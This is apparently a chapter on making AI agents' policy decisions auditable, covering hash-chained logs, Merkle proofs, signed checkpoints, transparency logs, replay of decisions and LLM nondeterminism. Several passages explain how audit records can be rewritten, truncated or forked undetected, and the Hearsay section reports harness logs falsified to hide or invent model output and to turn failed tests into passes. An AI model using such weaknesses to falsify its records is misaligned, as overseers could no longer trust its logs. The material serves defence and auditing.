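A secret key makes rewriting harder. KYA uses a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key, so someone who can only edit the database cannot make the second change in the table. However, the same key both creates and checks the hash, so an outside auditor who could check the log could also forge it. A digital signature avoids this because the auditor needs only the public key. Bellare and Yee's design was also "forward-secure", meaning that the logging machine regularly computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one, so a thief who steals today's key can't forge yesterday's records.

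KYA keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent. If someone deleted the whole chain for one run, every other chain would still verify. KYA also keeps a count of runs in another table, which an auditor could compare with the number of chains, but the person who deleted the chain may be able to edit that table too.

### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

An auditor needs every later record to check record 2 against a trusted last hash. In a busy log, that could mean millions of records, including other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree lets her check one record with a few hashes.

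Suppose the log has a fourth record. The software hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, the root:

```
              root = H(h12, h34)
             /                  \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /        \            /        \
      h1        h2          h3        h4
```

Changing any record changes the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, the company gives the auditor the record and two hashes, h1 and h34. This is an inclusion proof, and she checks it in four steps:

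1. Compute h2 from record 2.
2. Join h1 and h2, with h1 on the left, and hash them to get h12.
3. Join h12 and h34, with h34 on the right, and hash them.
4. Compare the result with the root that she already trusts.

If someone had changed the amount in record 2, the first step would give a different h2 and the last comparison would fail. The auditor learns nothing about records 1, 3 and 4 except some hashes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

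The company and the auditor have to join the hashes the same way. Swapping the left and right hashes changes the result, and so does joining the 64-character text of each hash instead of the 32 bytes it represents. The formula in Microsoft's audit specification doesn't specify whether to join text or bytes.

### What Microsoft's toolkit hashes

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses both structures. Each audit entry contains the hash of the previous one, and the entries' hashes are the leaves of a Merkle tree. Under version 1.0 of the draft specification, an entry's hash covers exactly nine fields. Several fields that matter for an audit are outside it:

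| Covered by the hash | Not covered |
|---|---|
| the entry's identifier and time | the policy version |
| the type of event | the policy engine's decision |
| the agent, the action and the resource | the rule that matched |
| additional data and the outcome | the hash of the action's arguments |
| the previous entry's hash | the identity of the approver |

Anyone who can edit the log can change the optional policy version field without breaking the chain. In the record of the $800 refund, for example, someone could replace the digest of the $1,000 rule with any other digest, and every check would still pass. This defeats the field's purpose, which is to expose a silent return to an older policy.

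Microsoft warns in the specification that software must not rely on the policy version, or on four other optional fields, to detect tampering. It doesn't give the same warning about the engine's decision or the matching rule, although the list of hashed fields also omits them. An edited entry could therefore show "allow" where the engine had returned "deny".

A contributor called sunilp (2026) added the policy version and two other fields to audit entries in *feat(audit): add arguments_hash, approver_did, policy_version to AuditEntry*, which Microsoft's project accepted on 22 May 2026. The contributor deliberately left these fields out of the hash. Including them would have made existing entries fail verification, because the software would have computed each old hash from a different set of fields. The contributor postponed the change to version 1.1 of the specification, in which the software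 will use a version number to determine which fields to hash.

That gap seems to have remained open at least into June. Microsoft's *Releases* covers versions of the toolkit up to 4.1.0, published on 9 June 2026, and mentions no change to the hashed fields. These notes are summaries and could omit a small change, so a company should check the code of the release it uses.

A company can work around the problem without waiting for version 1.1. The hash covers the field for additional data, which can hold anything, so the gate could store the policy digest, the decision and the matching rule there.

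Missing entries can also go undetected. The specification lists "sequential entry IDs" among its defences against actions that leave no record, but it uses part of a randomly generated string as each entry's ID, so a missing entry leaves no gap. If the software drops an event before adding it to the chain, the entries on either side link to each other and the chain still verifies.

The toolkit's entries also have no signature or keyed hash, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute the whole chain, as in the four changes to the refund log. Microsoft's *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence*, a record of the design decision, acknowledges that the chain does not protect against complete replacement without external anchoring, which means storing a hash of the log outside the operator's control. The developers rejected a blockchain as too slow and too complex to run.

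The specification allows external anchoring but states that the current implementation does not perform it. The function that should send hashes to an outside store only labels them "local". Even if it worked, it would send hashes that summarise the files agents changed during a session, and the toolkit tracks those changes in a separate chain from the audit log.

### What a chain cannot show by itself

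If someone deletes record 3 from the refund log, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain itself, so a log with its end missing looks like a shorter complete log. The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, accepts even an empty log, a behavior noted in its documentation. Someone can therefore hide a recent action without editing any records, by deleting everything from that action onwards.

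A company could also keep two chains that share record 1 and differ from record 2 onwards. It could show its bank the chain with an $800 refund and its auditor the one with a $400 refund. Both chains would pass verification, and the bank and auditor would discover the difference only if they compared their last hashes.

Signatures don't prevent this, because the company can sign both chains. They also don't prevent a full rewrite, because whoever holds the signing key can change any record, recompute the later hashes and sign them all again.

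### Checkpoints and transparency logs

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the number of records in the log at a given time and the log's last hash. For the refund log, it could be "15:00, 3 records, 07d2". The company sends it to an outside party, such as its audit firm. If the log later has fewer than three records, or its third record has a hash other than 07d2, the log has been altered. Because the company signed the checkpoint, it can't plausibly deny having sent it.

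A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the company sent it. With one checkpoint an hour, someone would have had 57 minutes after the $800 refund to rewrite the log. With one a minute, they would have had at most a minute. Each checkpoint is about 200 bytes, so even 1,440 a day would take up less than 300 kilobytes. The audit firm also has to notice when checkpoints stop arriving.

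Who stores the checkpoint matters more than the technology used to store it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain but accepts timestamping services, transparency logs and shared ledgers as alternatives, as long as it is clear who runs them and what assumptions they rely on. It notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but everyone must still trust the operator. Companies that send checkpoints outside their own systems mostly do so by choice. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

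A transparency log is an append-only log kept by a separate party, which issues proof that it has registered an entry. The Internet Engineering Task Force published an architecture for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as RFC 9943 in June 2026.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a way to use SCITT for agents' actions. It is an individual Internet-Draft, so like Farley's specification it is not a standard. Toraman intends it to become one, but no working group has adopted it, and it expires on 16 February 2027.

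Under Toraman's proposal, the $800 refund would go through these steps:

1. The gate writes a record of the action and the verdict in canonical form, adds the hash of the previous record and signs the result.
2. The company puts the record in a standard signed envelope, with the details that a transparency log needs to register it.
3. The log's operator adds the envelope to the log and returns a signed proof of registration.
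4. Months later, the auditor checks the company's signature and the operator's proof. She doesn't need access to the agent or to either party's servers.

The policy's identity is optional in this format, as it is in Microsoft's, but the signature covers it whenever the gate includes it. Nobody could change it afterwards without the company's signing key, and the registered copy would expose a change by someone who had that key. Toraman also notes that the software doesn't yet produce all the details that registration requires. Farley's decision receipts, which do define a policy digest, would need an adapter before a SCITT log could register them.

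Registration moves some of the trust from the company to the log's operator, who could also show different histories to different readers. A consistency proof helps prevent this by showing that a newer version of the log still begins with the older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h12, when the log had two records. When the log has four records, the operator sends her h34 and the new root. She hashes h12 and h34 together, and if the result equals the new root, records 1 and 2 have not changed.

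The auditor still knows only that her own view of the log is consistent over time. She and the bank have to compare roots to find out whether they have received different histories. Toraman's draft doesn't specify consistency proofs or this kind of monitoring, and Toraman warns in the abstract that registration alone does not rule out two histories.

### Proving that a secret policy was followed

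Unlike an auditor, a customer usually can't ask the company for the refund rule. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) asked how people could verify an automated decision about them without seeing everything behind it. Their goal was procedural regularity, which they defined as decisions made "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case".

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the rules is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people can't read source code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. Some rules have to stay partly secret. For example, tax cheats could exploit the criteria for choosing whom to audit. Even when a rule is public, a person may wonder whether it was the one used in her case. A customer whose refund the gate denied on Tuesday afternoon would have good reason to wonder, because the two servers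 were applying different limits.

Their alternative is to design the system so that it produces evidence of its own regularity. One of the tools they propose is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, the company chooses a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r, P)

where P is the policy. Because of r, nobody can find the policy by trial and error, as they could with a plain policy digest. If a dispute reaches court, the company shows the judge r and P, and the judge recomputes c. The company cannot substitute a more convenient policy, because it would have to find another pair with the same hash.

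Opening the envelope reveals the policy, at least to the judge. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can leave it closed. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. For the gate, the statement would be that the company knows some P and r for which

H(r, P) = c and E(P, D, x, n) = d

The customer knows the commitment c, her own request x and the decision d. The company could commit to private inputs, such as a fraud score, the same way it committed to the policy.

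Repeated hashing is a simple way to prove that a payment is within a single secret spending limit. If the limit is $500, the company takes a long random number, hashes it 500 times and publishes the result in advance. When the gate allows a $300 refund, the company reveals the value it had after 200 hashes. The customer hashes this value 300 more times and gets the published result. If the company had committed to a limit of $200, it would have hashed its random number only 200 times, and it would have to run SHA-256 backwards to find a value that gives the published result after 300 hashes. The customer learns that the limit is at least $300 but can't tell whether it is $500 or $10,000.

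Proving a denial would take a second published value that counts down from a maximum instead of up from zero. Someone would also have to check that both values represent the same limit, or the company could prove both "allow" and "deny" for the same request.

A policy with several conditions needs a general-purpose proof system. Engineers have to express the rule and the engine's behaviour as a large set of equations, where they can make another translation error. Checking a proof can be quick, but creating one takes far more computation than evaluating the rule. The method is therefore more practical for a few important decisions than for a gate that makes a million small ones a day. Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US diversity visa lottery.

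Even with a perfect proof, the decisions themselves can reveal parts of the policy. If the gate allows a refund of $499 and denies one of $501, customers who compare their results will know the limit almost exactly.

The company might also publish two commitments, one for each limit, and later use whichever suits it. To prevent this, the company has to register one commitment before the first decision, in a log where all readers see the same entries. Each policy change needs a new commitment with a start time. During a rollout, the company would have to show which commitment each server was using.

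Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. A company can apply an unfair rule consistently and prove that it did. They describe extending the tools to prove some substantive properties of a rule, such as that a lending rule ignores the applicant's race, but someone still has to decide which properties the rule should have.

### When the signed record is false

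A valid signature proves only what the signer asserted. If server A applied the $1,000 rule but recorded the digest of the $500 rule, the chain would still pass verification, the signature would be valid and a transparency log would register the record. Toraman acknowledges that a receipt does not show that its inputs were true or complete, or that the action had the described effect.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on coding agents. Such an agent is run by a harness, a program that passes messages between the language model and its tools and also writes the record. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness record events falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

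Careful reading did not reliably reveal alterations either. In a separate test, the researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Two language models caught 49% of the changes. A third caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human readers, judging by majority vote, caught 37%.

A second record, kept by a separate program outside the harness's control, worked much better. It covered the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an edit. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 false runs. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or edited text raised no false alarms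 on 84 unaltered records.

It also found a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's log left out tool calls that the model had requested. When SWE-agent rejected a reply, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also used a language model to review the code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company gave the same verdict on 15 of the 16.

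The second record, of traffic between the harness and the model, can't expose a false result that the harness sends to both the model and the log. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed software tests into passed ones before the model saw the results. Only the record of processes, which included each test's exit code (a number showing whether it had succeeded), revealed the change. An operator who controls both records could also falsify both. To check for this, the researchers compared their records of 708 calls with the model provider's own copies, and all matched exactly. These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work for payments.

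The same approach can be used for approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep records. For one email, the agent's signed log contains a confirmation from its own chat window and the gateway's records show delivery, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the claim is false, which the agent's log alone could not have shown.

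For the refund system, the payment processor's records could confirm that $800 left the company's account, but not which limit the gate had applied. The monitor could provide a second record of the limit, because it received server A's policy digest when the server loaded the new rules. This helps only if a different team runs the monitor and signs its records with a separate key. Someone who wanted to change the policy in the refund record would then need to falsify the monitor's records too, before either set reached an outside log. A compromised server could still send the same false digest to both the refund record and the monitor.

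## Re-running a past decision

With an intact record of the $800 refund and an archive of old policies, the auditor can replay the decision to check whether the recorded rules produce the recorded answer. The replay moves no money and doesn't involve the agent, which proposed the refund but didn't decide on it.

### The replay procedure

1. Verify the record. Check its hash, its signature and its place in the log, and note any masked fields.
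2. Fetch the policy by its digest. Hash the files again and confirm that they give the digest in the record.
3. Load the recorded engine version with its settings, and the reference data as it stood at the time.
4. Supply the stored answers from clocks and outside services, and block the live ones.
5. Evaluate the recorded request.
6. Compare the new result with the recorded one.

Styra's *Preview API*, part of its commercial version of OPA, can handle much of this. The auditor sends the request, the data, the rule files and the stored outside answers in one message, and the engine evaluates them without changing the live policy. By default, the engine combines what she sends with the rules and data it already holds, so if she forgets a file, it could use the current one without warning her. The `sandbox` option makes the engine use only what she sent.

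A rule may also call an outside service for data that the record doesn't contain. The replay should then stop instead of fetching a live answer. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agents' runs that works this way. If a replay that uses recorded answers diverges from the recording, it ends with an error.

Some differences between a replay and the original decision don't matter. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) describe a gate that checks agents' actions against versioned policies and supporting documents. They expect a replay to give the same decision, reasons and matching rules, but allow record identifiers and timestamps to differ. The replay must still evaluate the policy using the original time, because the gate checks whether documents are recent enough, and a risk assessment that was a week old at the decision may be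 a year old at the audit.

A "Replay" button may evaluate the old request under the current policy instead of the original one, as it does in Styra's management software. If the company had since returned to the $500 limit, the replay would return "deny" for the $800 refund, but that would not be evidence that the original "allow" was wrong.

### Match, mismatch and no result

The auditor replays two of server A's decisions under both sets of rules, with the stored fraud scores:

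| Request | Recorded result | Under the $500 rule | Under the $1,000 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | allow | deny | allow |
| $300 | allow | allow | allow |

If the record of the $800 refund contains the digest of the $1,000 rule, the replay matches because the recorded rules and inputs give the recorded answer. The $500 rule would have given a different answer. Both rules give the same answer for the $300 refund, so its replay would have matched even if the record contained the wrong digest.

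The results can also match because the engine made the same error both times. Running the rules on a second engine is a better test if its programmers worked independently. Toraman describes five programs, each in a different language, that check signed receipts for agents' actions. All five accepted a receipt dated to the 45th day of month 13. Three were ports of a fourth, which had been written using the fifth as a reference, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct.

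Now suppose the record contains the digest of the $500 rule and the result "allow", but the replay returns "deny". Server A may have logged the wrong digest, a mask may have changed the amount, or the auditor may have loaded the wrong engine settings. She can narrow down the cause by changing one input at a time. Replaying with the $1,000 rule returns "allow", and the rollout log shows that server A had switched to that rule at 14:01, so a wrong digest is the most likely cause. The mismatch shows that the record is inconsistent, but not that the gate should have denied the refund.

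Sometimes there is no result to compare. *Proof of Execution* (2026) divides what a decision depends on into three classes: deterministic steps, which can be replayed directly; outside inputs, which can be replayed if the system captured them; and anything else that could vary, which cannot be replayed. The refund limit is in the first class. The fraud score is in the second if the gate logged it and in the third if it didn't.

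The auditor should report such a case as "cannot be replayed" and name the missing input. Counting it as a match would hide the gap, and counting it as a mismatch would suggest an error that nobody has found. She can still confirm the decision if every possible value of the missing input leads to it. Under the $1,000 rule, the gate denies a $1,200 refund whatever the fraud score, so she can confirm that denial. She can't confirm the $800 "allow" this way, because a high enough score would have blocked it.

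### Can a record be complete in itself?

If a record contained everything needed for replay, an auditor would not have to search archives. Fatmi (2026) claims to provide such a record in *Faramesh*. Faramesh is a gate between an agent and its tools. It first rewrites each proposed action in a canonical form, with fields for the actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. An agent might write "Deploy the payments service to production", call a tool named `deploy` with the value `prod`, or call one named `release` with the value `production`. Faramesh converts all three to the same form, with the same hash.

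The gate evaluates only the canonical form of an action, so an auditor doesn't need the agent's original wording or reasoning to re-run a decision. But converting an action to that form can erase a difference that matters. In Fatmi's example, an email with the text "ok" and one with "ok" followed by a space get the same hash. Losing the space is harmless there, but it could matter in a password or a file name. If a faulty conversion turned "store credit" into "refund", the gate would evaluate the wrong action, and a replay from the canonical form would reproduce the same result without revealing the error.

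Fatmi calls a decision record complete if it meets two conditions. Someone must be able to evaluate the decision again under identical inputs, and to verify that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the sequence, without access to the agent's reasoning or the systems that carried out the action. The record has seven fields:

- a sequence number
- the hash of the canonical action
- the policy version
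- the hash of the relevant system state, such as budgets and approvals
- the decision
- the time
- the previous record's hash.

An auditor can't evaluate a rule on the hash of a request, so replay must need data beyond this record, although Fatmi says it doesn't. The paper defines replay as looking up the full action, policy and state from their identifiers, which requires an archive of each. The paper's example identifies the policy as "policies:v12", which may be a reassignable label like "v3". The record also has no field for the engine's version.

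The company could put the full objects in every record, but with 64 kilobytes of system state per decision, a million decisions would take up about 64 gigabytes a day. Fatmi's tests used states of 4 to 512 kilobytes. Even with the full objects, the auditor would need a copy of the engine and a public key from a source she trusts.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) sets a more realistic requirement that everything the decision relied on must appear in the record or in unchangeable files the record refers to. Policy digests and a well-kept archive can meet this requirement.

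Toraman does not claim that the draft standard for action receipts supports replay. A receipt can carry hashes of the policy, the data it read and the recorded inputs, but these don't specify how to evaluate the rules. To replay a decision, an outsider would also need the policy language's grammar, its operators, the order of evaluation, and test cases for checking that an engine follows them. Toraman leaves these to a separate specification.

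The order of evaluation alone can reverse a decision. Suppose a policy's first rule allows refunds up to $1,000 and its second denies refunds by any agent under review. An engine that stops at the first matching rule would allow an $800 refund by an agent under review, but an engine in which denials take priority, such as Cedar, would deny it. The policy's hash is the same in both cases. Toraman therefore forbids presenting a receipt's verdict as one that others can re-derive, or inferring from the hashes that the policy was in force.

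This gap matters most when organisations that use different engines exchange receipts. A company auditing its own OPA gate can close the gap by keeping the OPA release that produced the decision.

### Finding the files

Even when every file still exists, the auditor has to find the right ones. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested how much the organisation of the records matters. Their system, QuantHarness, uses language-model agents to turn a written trading idea into tested code. A model called the Judge reviews the code, and the system then freezes the approved version.

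The researchers took 44 records of such runs, covering 30 tasks. A language model acted as auditor and could make up to 12 calls to tools that listed, searched and read files. It saw each record in three forms:

| Form of the record | Required audit evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| All files, arranged by role and linked | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, numbered but unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
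| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

To count as replayed, a run had to pass two tests. First, when the software reran the checks and the backtest (a simulation of the strategy on past market data), the outcomes and file hashes had to match the record, though the trading profits didn't have to be identical. Second, the software had to reconstruct which version was final and whether the system had authorised it. The replay used the Judge's saved recommendation instead of running the Judge again.

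The zeros occur because neither of the other two forms provided a full set of inputs for the first test. These runs therefore belong under "cannot be replayed", not with replays that gave a different answer. For six of the unorganised records, though, the auditor found enough to complete the second test.

The difference between the organised and unorganised files also depends on the search tools. The auditor needed more than 20 items, and only the organised form let it look up several in one call. Given a week, a person might find everything in the unorganised files, but not in the final files, which lacked the intermediate evidence. The experiment used one model as auditor and rule-based strategies for Chinese shares. It supports indexing policies, data and engine versions by decision, but it is not a reason to expect 44 successes out of 44 from a refund gate.

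In 14 of the runs, the researchers had changed the code after the Judge approved it and disabled the check that would have detected the change. The system then used the approval for one version to freeze another, and the replays correctly reproduced this error.

### When data change after a decision

A gate can make the wrong decision if it uses old data. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe an example, the "new enemy" problem, in *Zanzibar*, their paper on the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text.

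Always using the latest list would prevent this, but data centres around the world would have to synchronise before every check. Zanzibar uses a token instead, called a zookie:

1. When Charlie saves the text, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest data and returns a token that encodes the time.
2. The document service stores the token with the text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token along with the request.
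4. Zanzibar checks Bob's access against a single snapshot of the data that is at least as recent as the token.

The times therefore have this order:

t(removal) < t(token) ≤ t(snapshot)

The snapshot must include Bob's removal. Yet Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy, because any sufficiently recent snapshot will do.

The token alone isn't enough for replay, since it sets only the earliest snapshot Zanzibar may use. Suppose the token dates from 10:05, Alice restores Bob's access at 10:10, and Zanzibar checks his access against a snapshot from 10:15. The answer is "allow", but a replay with the data from 10:05 would give "deny". Similarly, a recent enough list of support agents may be sufficient for the refund gate's live decision, but the auditor needs the exact list that the gate used.

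### Approvals that outlive a policy version

The rules can also change between a decision and the action. Suppose the gate allows another $800 refund at 9:00 on Thursday, under the $1,000 rule, but the payment system is busy and queues it. At 9:05 the managers lower the limit to $500. At 9:10 the payment system reaches the refund.

An auditor reviewing the gate's decision needs the policy that was in force at 9:00. That was the $1,000 rule, so the "allow" was correct, and judging it by the current rule would wrongly mark it as an error. At 9:10, the gate has to check whether the old approval still holds under the current rule. If it applied the old rule, it would pay out under a limit that the managers had withdrawn. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' design, a replay uses the old policy's hash and a live evaluation uses the active policy.

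The payment system can detect the change only if it can identify the policy the approval came from. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each approval carries version numbers for the authority behind it, along with the action's details. The enforcing software rejects the approval if a required number is out of date or if someone has changed an important detail, such as the amount. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies a similar rule to human approvals of coding agents' work. Each approval is valid once, for one exact version, so approving a plan doesn't authorise its next revision.

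Mao and colleagues' altered runs show that such a check works and how strict it is. The only alteration was a comment added to the code, which had no effect on what the code did. The system froze none of the 14 altered versions with the check on and all 14 with it off. A refund gate that compared policy digests this strictly would cancel every waiting approval whenever someone corrected a typo in the rules.

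A gate can avoid some needless re-evaluations by tracking only the facts that matter to a decision. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compared this approach with tracking the whole system state. Both detected all 15 outdated approvals in a set of test cases. Tracking the whole state led to 23 re-evaluations, including one after an approval lapsed needlessly, while tracking only the relevant facts led to 19 and no needless lapses. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so the figures don't predict savings in a real company. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant, and omitting one could leave an outdated approval in force.

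The gate could also re-evaluate the action under the current policy. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested this on multi-agent systems in which the agents' permissions had changed. Rereading the current policy let through every authorised action, but also one that it should have stopped. Adding a version check stopped the wrong actions but held back some authorised ones.

Re-evaluating a decision needs care when a person approved the action. In Faramesh, a manager's approval becomes a new fact rather than permitting the action directly, and the gate evaluates the action again with that fact under the policy then in force. If a manager had approved Thursday's refund at 8:55, that approval could satisfy the $500 rule's requirement at 9:10, but the gate's own "allow" from 9:00 could not.

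An approval can become outdated even if the policy stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company blocks a vendor after someone has approved payment of its invoice, and the block cancels the approval. A simple expiry time is a weaker protection because facts change at different speeds. *Approved Too Late* (2026) rechecked verdicts after the same delay in five simulated environments and found that 5.3% had changed in one and 48.4% in another.

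Whichever method the company chooses, it needs to make a separate record of the policy digest and the result for the payment at 9:10. With only the 9:00 record, an auditor would see an $800 payment made five minutes after the limit fell to $500 and couldn't tell whether anyone had rechecked it.

### Testing a new policy on old requests

Replay can also show what a policy change would do before it takes effect. Suppose the company is back at the $500 limit and the managers are considering $300. They run last month's 10,000 requests under both rules:

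| Amount | Requests | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 | 8,200 | allow | allow |
| $301 to $500 | 1,300 | allow | deny |
| Over $500 | 500 | deny | deny |

The change would affect 1,300 requests, or 13%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call such a comparison a "decision diff" and recommend inspecting it before a policy goes live. A reviewer who sees only that a number in a file changed from 500 to 300 can't tell whether the change affects ten customers or a thousand.

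The managers should rerun the current rule instead of using the logged results. If the limit was $1,000 for part of the month, an $800 refund from that period would be logged as "allow". Comparing the logged result with the proposed rule's result would count the refund as newly denied, although the current rule already denies it. Uber gives this reason for replaying its access logs on two engines, one with the current policies and one with the proposed change. The company built the tool after an accidental policy change left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders.

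Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* replays up to 90 days of access attempts in the same way. It lists who would gain or lose access, and reports "unknown" where it lacks information. It can't evaluate rules with conditions, such as the refund limit. It also fails on more than 5,000 log entries, so it couldn't handle the company's 10,000 requests.

Uber saves space by keeping one entry for each combination of actor, action and resource. That is enough to find a service that would lose access, but not to count affected requests. In such a log, an agent's repeated refunds from the same account could become a single entry that omits the amounts.

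An exact count is harder to get when one decision affects the next. Suppose the limits apply to the total refunded on each order, and a customer's order has two refund requests, for $400 and then $200. Under the current limit of $500, the gate allowed the $400 and denied the $200, which would have brought the total to $600. Under the proposed limit of $300, the gate would deny the $400, leaving the total at zero, and would then allow the $200.

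A simple replay gets the $200 request wrong. It adds $200 to the recorded total of $400 and returns "deny", so it reports one changed decision when there are two. The company can fix this by having the software recalculate each order's total during the replay.

A log of last month's requests can't contain the proposals an agent would have made after a denial that never happened. An agent that can't refund $400 might offer store credit, ask a manager or try two refunds of $200. In *Deny Without Disabling*, the gate rejected outdated proposals, and some of the agents that had made them received an explanation and one chance to submit a new proposal.

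The count of 1,300 could therefore be far from the real effect. If the limit applies to each refund and the agent splits every newly denied request in two, the gate will receive 2,600 smaller requests and allow them all, so the new limit will save nothing. If the agent gives up after each denial, the limit will block all 1,300 refunds.

Replay is better suited to comparing policies than to forecasting. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) collects each agent's proposals once and runs them through many sets of rules and budgets, so any difference in results comes from the rules or budgets. Running the agent again under each policy, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls "a new experiment, not a reproduction", would let it react to the policy, but its choices could also vary by chance.

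According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), Styra and Permit.io both sell software that replays old authorisation requests under changed policies. Neither product covers an agent whose effective policy also includes its model, prompt and list of tools. A new prompt could change which refunds the agent requests even if every rule in the gate stays the same.

To measure how the agent reacts, the managers could apply the $300 limit to a random 5% of orders for a week and compare the total refunded per order with the total for the other orders. If the agent is splitting refunds, the totals will be similar even though the gate denies more requests.

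## When a language model or a person decides

Replay under fixed rules depends on an engine that always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Some policies need judgement that such an engine can't supply. Suppose the managers add this to the refund policy: "Above $500, refund damaged goods if the customer's account is credible." No field in the request records whether the account is credible, so the company has to ask a language model or a person.

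### Policies that a model reads as text

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models, released that October, that classify text by interpreting a policy the developer supplies with each request. With such a model, the company can change its rules by editing a document, without an engineer turning it into code. But the model may interpret the sentence about credible accounts differently each time, whereas an engineer's misreading stays the same until someone corrects it.

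OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and one wrong label made the whole answer wrong. The larger model labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. Under such strict scoring, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

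The models also write out their reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this can include language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. An auditor therefore can't rely on the reasoning to show which clause applied.

General-purpose models can do the same job. In 2026, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 31B the facts of 150 cases with summaries of the relevant law, and asked the model to allow each action, deny it or send it for review.

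### What the record has to identify

With a model as the judge, the record has to identify more than it does for a fixed rule:

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Policy | the full text, or its digest and an archived copy |
| Prompt | everything sent to the model, including the instructions around the policy |
| Model | a digest of the weights (the numbers that training produced), or the provider's dated snapshot |
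| Sampling settings | the temperature and any random seed, as actually sent |
| Serving software | its version and settings, and the type and number of processors |
| Parser | the code that turns the model's text into "allow" or "deny" |

As with policy files, names can fail to identify the exact model or prompt behind a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its *gpt-oss-safeguard* software makes the model's identifier optional, so a company's code may not specify which model it used. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. After that, anyone with a log that held only a prompt's identifier would no longer be able to use it to retrieve the prompt's text.

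A company that rents a model can't record or control everything in the table. An older OpenAI guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, describes a "system fingerprint" that changes when OpenAI changes its server configuration. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses often vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company has removed the temperature setting from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface.

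### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt ought to give the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why it often doesn't:

1. Each score comes from long sums, and the computer rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order of the additions therefore affects the result.
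2. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The programs that do the sums, called kernels, choose the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. In a small batch, a kernel may split one sum among several processor cores to keep them busy.
3. The number of other requests at that moment can therefore change the last digits of a score.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that small change can put the other one first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverge.

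The model's results vary with the server's load, which the user can't see. In this case, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same batch always gives exactly the same result.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

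A one-word verdict has fewer places to diverge than a 1,000-token biography, but if the model reasons at length before its verdict, that reasoning can diverge in many places. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%).

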